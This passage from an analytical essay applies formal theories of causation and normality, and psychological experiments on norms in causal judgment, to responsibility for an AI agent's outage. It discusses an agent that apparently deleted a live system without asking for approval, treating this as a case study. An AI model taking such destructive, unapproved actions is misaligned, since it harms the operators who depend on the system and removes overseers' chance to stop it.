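When both factors are causes, as in the third row, people may still ask which was the greater cause. Each witness corrects one departure from the default and leaves the other in place, so the factor with the worse departure has the more normal witness and gets the higher grade. Halpern and Hitchcock use this to explain a pattern in legal judgments. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob merely failed to notice the petrol, they rank his carelessness as a lesser departure than Anne's negligence, so Anne gets the higher grade. If he threw the cigarette out of malice, Bob gets the higher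 grade. The law has a scale that runs from reasonable conduct to intended harm, but it's hard to see what scale would compare an engineer's excessive permissions with an agent's unprompted deletion.

The model leaves out much of the real case, including the second person's approval. It also assumes that asking would have prevented the outage. An engineer who wanted a quick repair might have approved the deletion, and the case would then resemble that of the backup assassin, because an approved deletion would have followed if the unapproved one had not happened. A = 1 is also an assumption, since it is unclear whether Kiro asked. These are questions about what happened or would have happened, and choosing a default cannot settle them.

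### Failing to act

When an agent deletes without asking, the deletion is an act and the failure to ask is an omission. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the dispute over whether omissions can be causes is also a dispute about defaults.

They return to the neighbour who did not water the flowers. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if the flowers die, so that D = H × (1 − W). The actual world (H, W, D) is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), in which the weather is cool, and the witness for the omission is (1, 1, 0), in which the neighbour waters the flowers. Each of the four main positions corresponds to a way of ranking these worlds.

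- Helen Beebee and Michael Moore hold that omissions are never causes. On this view not acting is always the default, so the world in which the neighbour waters the flowers is less normal than the actual one. Only the heat is a cause.
- David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions like this one are genuine causes. Watering is at least as normal as not watering, and the two witnesses may be equally normal.
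- Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary causal status. Both witnesses are normal enough to count, but the one with cool weather is much more normal, so the heat is a much better cause.
- Sarah McGrath holds that the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. If she was, the world in which she waters them is at least as normal as the actual one.

Beebee and Moore's position requires a clear line between acting and not acting, but Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that there always is one. If an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, she could be described as doing something or as merely not breathing. An AI agent's conduct is at least as hard to classify, because "it deleted without asking" and "it failed to ask before deleting" describe the same event.

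Lewis and Schaffer's position counts too many things as causes. If the neighbour's omission killed the flowers, so did the omission of every other neighbour, and of a stranger across town who had never heard of the flowers. McGrath's position avoids both difficulties, but it makes causation partly a matter of what people ought to do.

*Absence and Abnormality* argues that positions like McGrath's face counterexamples from "double-prevention mechanisms", which work by removing something that would have blocked a result. For example, a release system might publish new code unless a test raises an alarm. On most days there is no alarm and the code goes out. The absence of an alarm is normal, so under the witness rule it cannot be a cause of the release, yet it seems to be part of how the system produces the release. This looks like a real problem for the rule, and it matters for software, which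 often works this way.

#### The overseer who does not intervene

Now suppose a person is overseeing the agent and could stop it. Let S be 1 if she does. The outage equation becomes O = A × (1 − S), which is the flower equation with the agent in place of the weather and the overseer in place of the neighbour. On Beebee and Moore's view, only the agent's act is a cause. On Lewis and Schaffer's view, the inaction of the overseer and of every colleague who had access to the off switch is also a cause. On McGrath's view, the overseer's inaction is a cause only if she was supposed to stop the agent.

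Calling someone an overseer suggests that she reviewed what the agent did, but the way people use agents often makes this impractical. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so she can't review each one without losing the benefit of having the agent. Reviewing overall patterns instead is too coarse, because some harms become visible only after the fact. They conclude that much of her oversight has to come earlier, when she writes the rules the agent works under and specifies when it must hand a decision back to her.

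If they are right, letting a particular message go out unreviewed is normal. The more plausible departure from normal is an earlier omission, such as never having told the agent to hand over messages from journalists. A causal model that includes only the moment of sending has no variable for that omission, so the omission can't count as a cause in it. Baum and colleagues also hold that the person in charge must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. Their claim is about responsibility and does not make her a cause of everything the agent does.

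The default can also depend on circumstances. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a dam that holds in abnormally heavy rain and saves a town from flooding. If dams hold by default, the rule implies that the dam did not cause the town's escape. They suggest that what is typical of a dam may depend on the rain, so breaking would not be atypical in such a storm. Similarly, an overseer's inaction may be normal at first but become abnormal once the agent has asked her for a decision.

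*AUDITA* builds something like McGrath's position into its choice of variables. It represents an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to send a halt command, only if someone had a duty to act. This excludes the omissions of a stranger across town, who had no such duty. An audit can also find that a supervisor should have sent the command but that sending it would have changed nothing. The drawback is that duties have to be recorded beforehand, so a company that registers few duties will have few omissions that an audit can count against it.

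The legal scholar Andrew Simester holds that an omission can cause an outcome, but that failing to prevent an outcome cannot relieve someone else of causal responsibility for it. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, replies that Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes at all. Simester's second claim holds in the model, at least to the extent that the overseer's failure to intervene does not stop the agent's act from being a cause. The witness for the agent's act is a world in which the overseer still does nothing, so whether she should have intervened does not affect whether that witness is normal enough. Her failure can only change whether the agent's act or her omission gets the higher grade.

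### Systems that people expect to fail

Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who had agreed to water the flowers but whom everyone knew to be unreliable. The prescriptive norm is that she waters them, but the statistical norm is that she doesn't. He asked whether her unreliability would make her less of a cause, and whether people could then escape moral responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that she would be no less to blame, but that people might see her as less of a cause and assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her.

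The same question arises when a company deploys an agent it knows makes mistakes. If frequent mistakes become the default, the agent's act no longer counts as a cause, as in the second and fourth rows of the table. The hunch implies that the deployer's decision would then become more of a cause.

Experiments on people give mixed support. In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) used a story in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her without one when she needs it. Information about what professors or assistants usually did had no significant effect on judgments of who caused the problem. Information about the individual's habits did, but contrary to the hunch, participants were more inclined to call someone the cause if he habitually took pens. In one study of 216 people, a habitual pen-taker who had permission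 was rated higher as a cause than a man who broke the rules but rarely took pens. A further study of 760 people again found an effect of the individual's habits but not the group's.

Sytsma and colleagues suggest that people use "caused" to express something close to moral responsibility. A habitual jaywalker seems more blameworthy for an accident than someone who jaywalks once, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely.

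One objection is that pens run out, so a person who takes them often may really have contributed more to the shortage. Kirfel and Lagnado (2017), in *Oops, I did it again*, removed this complication by using a printer that breaks only if it receives two orders at the same time. The printer follows the same equation as the permissions and the deletion. The 81 participants included in the analysis rated a person's causal contribution from 0 to 10. The average was 6.06 if the person had printed all week and 4.80 if the person had printed only on the day the printer broke. When printing broke a company rule, the averages were 7.09 for repeated violations and 5.62 for a single one. The other person's rating fell when the first person printed often. Kirfel and Lagnado acknowledge that some participants may have thought that frequent printing wore the machine out.

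Other results fit the hunch better. People see someone who acts unusually as more of a cause, and *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021) explains this finding by what that person can know. If the other person's behaviour is predictable, the one acting unusually can take it into account. *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* reports that participants credited the person acting unusually with more knowledge of what their peers would do. If this explanation extends to deployers, knowing an agent's record makes a company more of a cause in people's eyes.

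The experiments conflict on whether an expected failure makes someone less of a cause. They are also an imperfect guide to the deployer's case, because the people sharing the printer did not choose each other, while a deployer chooses an agent, as a homeowner chooses a neighbour.

The formal framework can represent either result. The habitual pen-taker is the better cause if habitual pen-taking counts as the more serious departure from a norm, and he isn't if it counts as normal. Halpern and Hitchcock intend this flexibility, but it means their theory predicts neither result until someone specifies the defaults.

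We can blame a deployer's choice of an AI agent without excusing the agent. We can add a variable that is 1 if the deployer gives the task to an agent with a poor record and 0 if it chooses a reliable one. If choosing a reliable agent is the default, the deployer's choice is a cause whether or not the agent's mistakes are normal. If the agent's default is to do what it was designed to do, its mistake is also a cause. This seems better than using the agent's error rate to set the default, which would make an agent less of a cause of harm the more often it failed.

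### Chains of unusual conditions

An agent's mistake can have consequences well beyond the system it was working on. Halpern and Hitchcock use *Regina v. Faulkner*, an 1877 Irish case, to show how an early event can become less of a cause as its consequences spread. In their telling, a match sets fire to rum aboard a ship, the ship burns, its insurer Lloyd's loses a lot of money, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. His widow sues, and the court finds that the match was not a legal cause of his death.

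In the reported case, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham*, a sailor named Robert Faulkner bored into a cask to steal rum, lit a match to see by, and set fire to the ship. The opinions in Justia's *Regina v. Faulkner* concern whether he burned it maliciously, and they contain no claim by a widow. The court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. The longer story differs from this case but is still useful as a hypothetical.

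Each step needs both the previous event and some further condition:

- rum ignites = min(match, rum nearby)
- ship destroyed = min(rum ignites, other flammable material)
- insurer's loss = min(ship destroyed, Lloyd's insures the ship)
- suicide = min(insurer's loss, executive is unstable)

Halpern and Hitchcock treat the match and the four further conditions as atypical, so the actual world contains five atypical things. To show that the suicide depended on the match, we must remove the match and keep all four conditions, since without any one of them the match would not have led to the suicide. That witness contains four atypical things, so it is more normal than the actual world, and the match is a cause. To show that the suicide depended on the insurer's loss, we need only keep the executive's instability. That witness contains one atypical thing, so the loss is a much better cause than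 the match.

The number of unusual conditions the match needed weakens it as a cause. Distance, time and the number of steps don't matter in themselves. In an example from Lewis, he writes a strong letter of recommendation for a candidate, who gets the job and displaces a second candidate, who takes another job and displaces a third. The third goes to a different university, meets a spouse there and has a child, who later dies. Lewis thought his letter was a cause of the death, but a highly "sensitive" one, because small changes in the circumstances would have broken the chain.

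The fading therefore depends on the defaults as well. Faulkner's ship was carrying £50,000 worth of rum, sugar and cotton. Anyone would expect to find rum and flammable material on such a ship, and presumably insurance too. If we make these three conditions the default, the best witness for the match is a world in which nobody lights a match and only the executive's instability is atypical. That world is now also the best witness for the insurer's loss, so the two get the same grade and the match has not faded at all.

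An agent's actions often pass through systems that behave this predictably. If an agent deletes a record and the company's software copies the deletion to every backup, as designed, the deletion is as good a cause of the missing backups as any later step. If customers lose data only because a backup had also failed the night before and an employee had ignored the warning, the agent's act is a weaker candidate for a cause, though it could still be one, as the match is in Halpern and Hitchcock's version.

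### What limits the choice of default

Causal claims about agents would be worth little if anyone could pick any default. The choice is restricted partly because people don't rank worlds one at a time. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, calculate that a doctor who considers five yes-or-no variables faces 32 possible worlds and more than 10³⁵ ways of ranking them without ties. Nobody could hold such a ranking in mind, so they propose that people derive most of it from the equations and remember only the exceptions. An analyst who has to start from default values in this way has less room to adjust the ranking to suit a preferred verdict. But the outage model has only four combinations of defaults, and they already cover every verdict, so the more important restrictions have to come from the reasons for choosing one default over another.

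Halpern and Hitchcock say that some defaults are more natural or better motivated than others for a given purpose, but they offer no procedure for finding them. The examples above suggest two questions about any proposed default. The first is whether there is evidence for it from before the outcome, such as a written rule, a design document or a record of past behaviour. Amazon's later requirement of peer review, for example, can't show that working without review was abnormal at the time. The second is whether the same kind of norm is used throughout. The verdict "only the permissions" comes from judging the engineer by the rules and the agent by its habits, and anyone who does this should be able to explain the difference. There may be a good reason, for instance that the company had a rule about permissions but none about what agents may delete.

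Some norms cannot supply a default. In the story about the pens, a department policy determined who could take them, so we could tell that the professor had broken a rule before asking what caused the problem. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a norm like "don't cause problems" would not work this way, because we would have to know what caused the problem before we could tell whether anyone had violated the norm.

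The rule "Do not cause harm" has the same defect when applied to AI agents. Suppose it is the only norm that applies to the deletion. If we assume the deletion was abnormal, then it was a cause of the outage and violated the rule, which makes it abnormal. If we assume it was normal, then it was not a cause and did not violate the rule, which makes it normal. Both lines of reasoning are consistent, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

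One way to avoid the circle is to read "cause" in the rule as the but-for test, which requires only the equation. Everyone whose conduct the outage depended on has then broken the rule, including the agent and the engineer who gave it broad permissions. Another way is to forbid actions that are likely to lead to harm. That likelihood depends on a general tendency, which we can judge before any harm occurs. The simplest way is to use a rule about conduct, such as "ask before deleting a live system". We can check whether an agent followed that rule without deciding what caused the outage.

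## Do people's causal judgments depend on what they regard as normal?

Halpern and Hitchcock added a normality ordering to the theory of causation partly because psychologists had found that norms influence people's causal judgments. Without that influence, we could learn little about how people reason from a theory's verdicts under different defaults. In most of the experiments, participants read a short story in which two events lead to an outcome, then rate how far they agree that one of the events caused it. Researchers change what is usual, required or intended in the story but keep the equation the same, so a change in the ratings should come from the norm or from something people infer from it.

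### The pens

In the best-known experiment, published in 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser used the original version of the story about the receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Assistants may take pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both take them, despite the receptionist's emailed reminders.

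Participants rated how much they agreed that the professor caused the problem, and that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both of them. The philosopher Julia Driver had suggested that people might be reacting to unusual behaviour and not to wrongdoing as such. Her suggestion can't explain this result, because the story describes both acts as usual.

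The effect was weaker when Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment. They collected answers online from 151 people, each of whom read one of three versions of the story. Participants who read the original version rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. Knobe and Fraser's averages would be 6.2 and 2.8 on that scale, so the gap shrank by more than half. The professor's average was also now close to the midpoint of 4, so participants on average no longer agreed that he had caused the problem.

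A better test compares the same person's act with and without the rule. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a version by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues in which professors are also allowed to take pens. In that version, participants were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Researchers call this effect abnormal inflation. When an outcome needs two factors, people rate a factor as more of a cause if it violates a norm.

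A norm can also change which cause people pick. In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat startles her, she steps into his path and they collide. Participants overwhelmingly named the cat as the cause, but when the story added a rule against rollerblading there, they overwhelmingly named Mark.

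In these stories the experimenter supplies the norm, but people also bring their own. Icard and colleagues cite a study of abortion and euthanasia in which participants read about the same events, but those with opposing moral views reached opposing judgments about what the people performing these acts had caused. This is the clearest experimental case of a disagreement about norms leading to a disagreement about causes.

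### Wires and rolling balls

Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe showed in 2009 that the effect occurs even when no one does anything wrong. In their story, a machine short-circuits if two wires touch its battery at the same time. Participants rated a wire as more of a cause if touching the battery violated a functional norm about where the wire was supposed to be.

Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, confirmed this with 3,000 participants, who read about either a similar machine or an alien with a malfunctioning organ. A part that was out of place or not working properly scored about 1 to 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than the same part when nothing was wrong with it. Gill and colleagues excluded another 2,060 people who had failed an attention check or shared an internet address with another participant. They excluded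 a lot of people, but the effect is large and agrees with the earlier study.

People also tend to choose events that break a rule when they predict what will cause an outcome. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, showed people short videos in which two balls collide and one of them heads for a goal through a forked tube, which a paddle can block. The instructions said either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it did. Each video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what "will cause" it to get there. In the first experiment, with 275 people, the odds of choosing an event were 2.7 to 14 times higher when it broke the rule, depending on the video. A second experiment with 359 people gave similar results. In a third, with 365, people also favoured whichever event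 had happened last.

In the fourth experiment, 211 participants first learned what usually happened, such as the balls missing each other, by watching five videos instead of being told a rule. Some saw plain balls and read that only physics moved them, while others saw balls with faces and read that people were controlling them. Participants attributed more intention to the balls with faces, but Henne and colleagues found no significant difference in how strongly the norm affected the choice of cause.

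A sample of 211 could easily be too small to detect a modest difference, and the norm's effect was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for how responsible people thought the first ball was. So the experiment shows that the effect occurs with very simple objects, but it doesn't rule out that judgments of responsibility play some role.

### When someone else breaks the rule

People can rate a factor as less of a cause because something else was abnormal, an effect called causal superseding that Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues showed in 2015. Halpern and Hitchcock's witness rule doesn't capture this effect, because when an outcome needs two factors, whether one of them counts as a cause under the rule depends only on that factor's own default.

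In one story, Alex wins a board game if a coin comes up heads and the total of two dice is high enough. In one version he needs a total above 2, which is almost certain. In the other he needs a total above 11, which takes a double six. In both versions he gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin flip when he had needed the double six, though the odds of heads were the same.

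Rules also affect causal judgments. Suzy and Billy walk into a room where a motion detector goes off only if two people are present. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause of the detector going off if Billy was not supposed to be there, although her own conduct had not changed.

Superseding disappeared when either factor alone was enough to produce the outcome. If the detector went off whenever at least one person was in the room, Billy's trespass made no difference to Suzy's rating. The same was true in the game when Alex could win with either the coin or the dice. An explanation therefore has to take account of both the norms and the structure of the case.

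### The necessity-sufficiency model

Icard and colleagues proposed a model in which people judge a candidate cause by its necessity (whether the outcome would have failed to occur without it) and its sufficiency (whether the outcome would have occurred with it, even if the background had been somewhat different). In the model, people give more weight to a factor's sufficiency the more normal it is, and more weight to its necessity the more abnormal it is.

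The model represents this as a process of imagining possibilities. Let *c* be the normality of the candidate cause and *a* the normality of the other factor, each between 0 and 1. Each number combines how often the event happens with how acceptable it is, and represents how readily people imagine it.

1. Imagine that the candidate occurs, with probability *c*, or that it doesn't, with probability 1 − *c*.
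2. If it doesn't occur, keep the other factor as it actually was and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests necessity.
3. If it does occur, imagine the other factor afresh, so that it occurs with probability *a*, and check whether the outcome follows. This tests sufficiency.
4. Repeat. The candidate's causal strength is the share of checks that come out positive.

In the long run this gives

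strength = (1 − *c*) × necessity + *c* × sufficiency.

When the outcome needs both factors, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is *a*, so the strength is 1 − *c* + *ca*. When either factor is enough and both are present, removing one does not change the outcome, so necessity is 0. Sufficiency is 1, so the strength is *c*.

Suppose an outcome requires two factors, one abnormal, with a normality of 0.1, and one normal, at 0.9. Imagine 100 possibilities for the abnormal factor. In 90 it is absent, so the outcome does not occur. In the other 10 it is present, and in 9 of those the normal factor is present too, so the outcome occurs. These 99 positive checks give the abnormal factor a strength of 0.99. The normal factor is absent from 10 of its 100 possibilities, and all 10 are positive checks. It is present in the other 90, but only 9 of those also include the abnormal factor, so the normal factor's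 strength is 0.19.

| | Strength of the abnormal factor (0.1) | Strength of the normal factor (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors needed | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Either factor enough | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first row reproduces abnormal inflation. Superseding also follows, because lowering *a* lowers 1 − *c* + *ca*. When either factor is enough, *a* drops out of the formula, so superseding should disappear. Icard and colleagues designed the model with these three findings in mind, so fitting them is weak evidence for the model.

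The prediction in the second row was new. When either factor alone is enough to produce the outcome, people should rate a factor as *less* of a cause if it violates a norm. Icard and colleagues called this abnormal deflation and tested it in two experiments, each with 480 recruits and four stories. In the first experiment Billy broke a rule or followed one, and in the second the norm was statistical. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the factor had caused the outcome.

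| Kind of norm | Structure | Factor violates the norm | Factor conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (426 people analysed) | Both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | Either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical (370 people analysed) | Both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The prediction held for both kinds of norm. When one person was enough to set off the detector, participants saw Billy as less of a cause if he was not supposed to be in the room. This is surprising because we would naturally expect a wrongdoer to seem more of a cause whatever the causal structure.

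Deflation is also hard to explain with Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking. If either person can set off the detector, the witness for Billy's entry is a world in which nobody enters. Forbidding him to enter makes that world more normal compared with the actual one. So if we used the ranking to compare the two versions of the story, Billy should seem a better cause when he breaks the rule, but participants thought the opposite. Halpern and Hitchcock proposed the ranking for comparing causes within a single story, though, as Gill and colleagues point out, so this result limits their account but doesn't refute it.

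#### A second prediction

The model also predicts how inflation and superseding combine when an outcome needs both factors. A violation should raise a factor's rating more if the other factor is abnormal too. Gill and colleagues tested this with 1,000 people who each read one of five stories about moral rules. In one story, Sam and Brook take the last two copies of a new book from a library, and either may be sneaking his copy out because unpaid late fees bar him from borrowing. The 3,000 people who read about machines and aliens provided a second test.

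The table gives the model's strengths for Sam, using 0.1 for a violation and 0.9 for conformity. The last two columns show the change in observed ratings from the case where both factors conform, calculated from the differences Gill and colleagues report.

| Who or what violates a norm | Model | Moral rules | Functional norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the factor that people rate | 0.99 | +2.30 | +0.98 |
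| Only the other factor | 0.19 | −0.88 | −1.49 |
| Both | 0.91 | +1.87 | +0.06 |

The effect went in the predicted direction. Breaking a moral rule raised Sam's rating by 2.75 points if Brook had also broken it and by 2.30 if Brook had not. For functional norms, the increases were 1.55 and 0.98. The observed interaction is much smaller than the model's interaction with values of 0.1 and 0.9, which give increases of 0.72 and 0.08. However, those values are only illustrations, and others produce a smaller gap.

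The bottom row is more informative. With these values, the model gives the same strength whether both factors violate a norm or neither does. People's ratings for the wires and organs matched this almost exactly. With moral rules, however, people rated two wrongdoers as each much more of a cause than two people who had done nothing wrong. The model can fit this difference by assigning different values to the two kinds of norm, but moral wrongdoing may also affect the ratings in some other way.

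The data also count against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation among the candidates. If they did, Brook's rating would fall by as much as Sam's rises when Sam breaks the rule. But Sam's rating rises more when Brook is also at fault, while Brook's falls less (0.43 points, against 0.88 when Brook has done nothing wrong). Convincing people that one person was at fault lowers their rating of the other, but by much less than it raises the rating of the person at fault.

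Two other mathematical models also predict inflation and superseding. One of them, SAMPLE, usually gets the interaction backwards. With normality values of 0.1 and 0.9, it gives an increase of 0.08 when the other factor is abnormal and 0.42 when it is normal. Its defenders could choose different values, but they would have to explain why Sam and Brook differ in normality when both do the same thing.

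### What is usual

The evidence about statistical norms is more mixed. In the experiments on deflation, an unusual factor gained 1 point when both factors were needed for the outcome, while a factor that broke a rule gained 2.24. Gill and colleagues found no interaction when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged draws from urns with known proportions of coloured balls. They suggest that the interaction may not exist for statistical norms, or that people may treat a task full of explicit probabilities as a mathematical puzzle instead of thinking about causes as they ordinarily do.

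Studies of the pen story also gave conflicting results. In 2009 Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby told participants that professors always took pens and assistants never did. They expected participants to see the assistant as more of a cause than in the original story, because his act was now unusual, but found no significant difference. They did find a significant difference for the professor when they compared their results with Knobe and Fraser's after the fact. Sytsma and colleagues distrusted that comparison because the two groups of students came from different countries and one study had only 18 participants. In their own experiments, described earlier, a person's habits affected causal judgments but a group's habits did not.

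Livengood, Sytsma and Rose (2017), in *Following the FAD*, argue that formal theories built on defaults still get some simple cases wrong because they give too little priority to rules about what people should do. The same worry applies to any model that turns frequency and permission into a single number, as the necessity-sufficiency model does. Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine the two. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, announced a lecture in which Knobe would present a theory of how people judge what is normal and apply it to causes, innate traits and diseases. The announcement contains no new experimental results, but the topic matters because the formula's accuracy depends on the numbers we put into it.

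### What the person knew

Most of these stories describe people who know the rule they are breaking. Güver and Kneer report that, in experiments by Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips, participants judged people who unknowingly broke a norm to be no more of a cause than people who followed it. Kirfel and Phillips think that participants don't regard such a person's behaviour as abnormal, and so are less likely to imagine the person acting differently.

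This fits Kirfel and Lagnado's explanation of the ratings for unusual actions, which also depends on what the person could know. Whether an act counts as abnormal seems to depend partly on how things looked to the person who did it, so a description of only what happened and what the rules were would leave out something that participants use.

### Rules with no point

If people use norms to decide which alternatives to consider, a rule should matter only if following it would have made a difference. Güver and Kneer tested this in five experiments with 2,688 participants in total. One story takes place at a music festival. Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd without knowing that it can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it and several people are injured. The story mentions no rule that Mark breaks, or it adds one of three:

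- a relevant rule, against smoking
- an irrelevant rule, against going topless, which Mark breaks by attending in his underwear
- a silly rule, that everyone should wear a green cap to help break a world record

A second story follows the same pattern. Mark leaves rubbish bags outside his building, sparks from a construction site set them alight, and the building catches fire. The relevant rule forbids leaving objects near the entrance. The irrelevant one requires blue bags instead of grey ones, and the silly one requires tenants to tie their bags with a sailor's knot.

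The table shows how much each rule raised Mark's rating as a cause, in units of Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Story and design | Relevant rule | Irrelevant rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival, each person reads one version (195 people) | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Festival, two versions side by side (287) | 0.70 | 0.09 | about 0 |
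| Rubbish fire, each person reads one version (212) | 1.85 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Rubbish fire, two versions side by side (354) | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

People who read a single version rated Mark as more of a cause when he was wearing the wrong clothes or had tied the wrong knot. Two further experiments, with 960 and 680 people, found the same thing, with effects between 0.57 and 0.81 for the pointless rules. Some participants in those experiments judged how foreseeable an injury was before learning that one had happened. Breaking a pointless rule did not make an injury seem more foreseeable, but it still raised Mark's rating as a cause once participants knew the outcome.

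This is a problem for at least the simplest form of the necessity-sufficiency model. If Mark had worn the cap, the powder would still have burned, so a comparison with the world where he follows the rule gives no reason to raise his rating. A defender could say that breaking any rule makes everything Mark does seem less normal, including smoking. But the model doesn't explain why breaking a rule would affect how normal his other acts seem, and it would be hard to say in advance which rules should matter.

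When participants saw the two versions side by side, most of the effect of irrelevant or silly rules disappeared. More than 70 percent gave Mark the same causal rating with and without such a rule. Some may have done so only to appear consistent, since they could easily see the one difference between the versions. But they had the same reason to appear consistent when the rule was relevant to the accident, and the effect of that rule remained substantial. About two thirds of participants in the festival study and 58 percent in the rubbish study rated Mark's causal role differently when he had broken the relevant rule.

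## Is the influence of norms on causal judgment an error?

Most participants who compared two versions of the festival story still gave weight to the smoking ban when judging whether Mark caused the injuries. Whether this was a mistake depends on what a claim like "Mark caused the injuries" means. If it only describes what produced the outcome, the ban is irrelevant, because his cigarette would have ignited the powder whether or not the festival allowed smoking. But the ban matters if the claim also expresses a view about who should have acted differently.

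### Is everything an outcome depended on equally a cause?

John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that singling out one of them has no philosophical justification. David Lewis declined to discuss the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people pick a cause. Ned Hall wrote that a complete list of a forest fire's causes includes the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning. Hitchcock and Knobe, who quote all three in *Cause and Norm* (2009), call this view egalitarian.

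The view is attractive because it separates facts about the world from facts about the speaker. An Amazon spokesperson who names the permissions as the cause of the outage and a journalist who names the agent are choosing from the same list of causes, and neither has discovered something about the outage that the other missed. On this view, selecting a cause is a practical choice, and it is an error only if someone treats that choice as a finding about how the outage happened.

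If people understand that an outcome needed two acts, an egalitarian should expect them to agree that each act caused it, even if they would mention only one. In the pen experiment, however, participants disagreed that the assistant caused the problem. Perhaps they took "caused the problem" to mean "was *the* cause of the problem", but that doesn't explain why they chose the professor as the cause. To explain that choice, an egalitarian needs a psychological account, and several of the main ones appeal to blame or responsibility.

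### Blame, responsibility and accountability

The psychologist Mark Alicke holds that the wish to blame distorts causal judgment. He thinks people often disapprove of someone first and then exaggerate his causal role to justify their disapproval, rather than working out what he did and intended before deciding whether to blame him. In Alicke's 1992 experiment, participants read about a speeding driver who collides with another car. Some read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Participants saw the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause of the crash, although what he had left at home had no bearing on it.

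Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood think that people whose causal judgments follow norms are using the word "cause" correctly. On their account, the ordinary concept is partly normative, so "he caused the accident" means something close to "he is responsible for the accident". As *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* recounts, Sytsma repeated the driving study and found that participants also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver. Driving ability is relevant to responsibility for a crash, so Alicke's result was no longer clear evidence of bias. The responsibility account also fits the higher causal ratings that habitual pen-takers received.

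Cases with pointless rules distinguish these two accounts better than the driver case does. Sytsma has written that the rule-breaking must be connected to the outcome, so on his account a missing green cap should make no difference. On Alicke's account, anything that makes people disapprove of Mark can make a difference. Participants who read a single version of the story did rate Mark as more of a cause when he had broken a pointless rule. The same thing happened in a third story, in which a wild boar startles a hiker, who tumbles into the path of a bullet Mark has fired at a shooting range. Mark was rated as more of a cause if he had sneaked crisps and a soft drink into the range against the rules.

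Sytsma could reply that a man who ignores rules seems careless in general. Güver and Kneer looked for inferences of this kind. Pointless rules did not significantly change how far participants thought Mark knew about the injuries or wanted them. They did make an accident seem more foreseeable, but only to participants who already knew that it had happened, which suggests hindsight bias. When the analysis controlled for how much participants blamed Mark, the rules no longer had a significant effect on how much they saw him as the cause. This fits Alicke's account, but participants gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't establish which judgment came first.

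On a more permissive responsibility account, anything that raises perceived responsibility can also raise causation. This could accommodate the green cap, but it would also imply that a sexist juror's causal judgments use the concept correctly, and Sytsma rejects that kind of influence.

Alicke has more trouble explaining the effect of relevant rules. Güver and Kneer treat the effect of silly rules as a bias because it disappears when people compare the two versions. By the same reasoning, the part of the smoking ban's effect that remains after the comparison is probably not a bias. They suggest that a defender of Alicke could liken this remaining effect to framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether a description mentions lives saved or lives lost, and keep doing so after someone points out the inconsistency. But if a bias can either disappear or persist on reflection,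 comparing versions side by side is a poor test for bias.

The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann attribute the influence of norms to ambiguous wording in the question. "Did Mark cause the injuries?" can mean "Did his act produce them?" or "Is he accountable for them?" People who understand it as a question about accountability are not making a causal judgment, so they cannot be making a causal error. Sytsma and Livengood, by contrast, think that responsibility is part of the concept of causation.

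Samland and Waldmann's account predicts that norms will stop influencing causal judgments if researchers reword the question so that it cannot be about accountability. In 2016 they reported that breaking a rule changed whom participants named as the cause but did not raise their estimates of how strongly that person's action affected the outcome. The experiments with colliding balls fit the account less well. Henne and colleagues asked what "will cause" a ball to reach the goal, and rules still affected the answers, although nothing had yet happened that anyone could be held accountable for.

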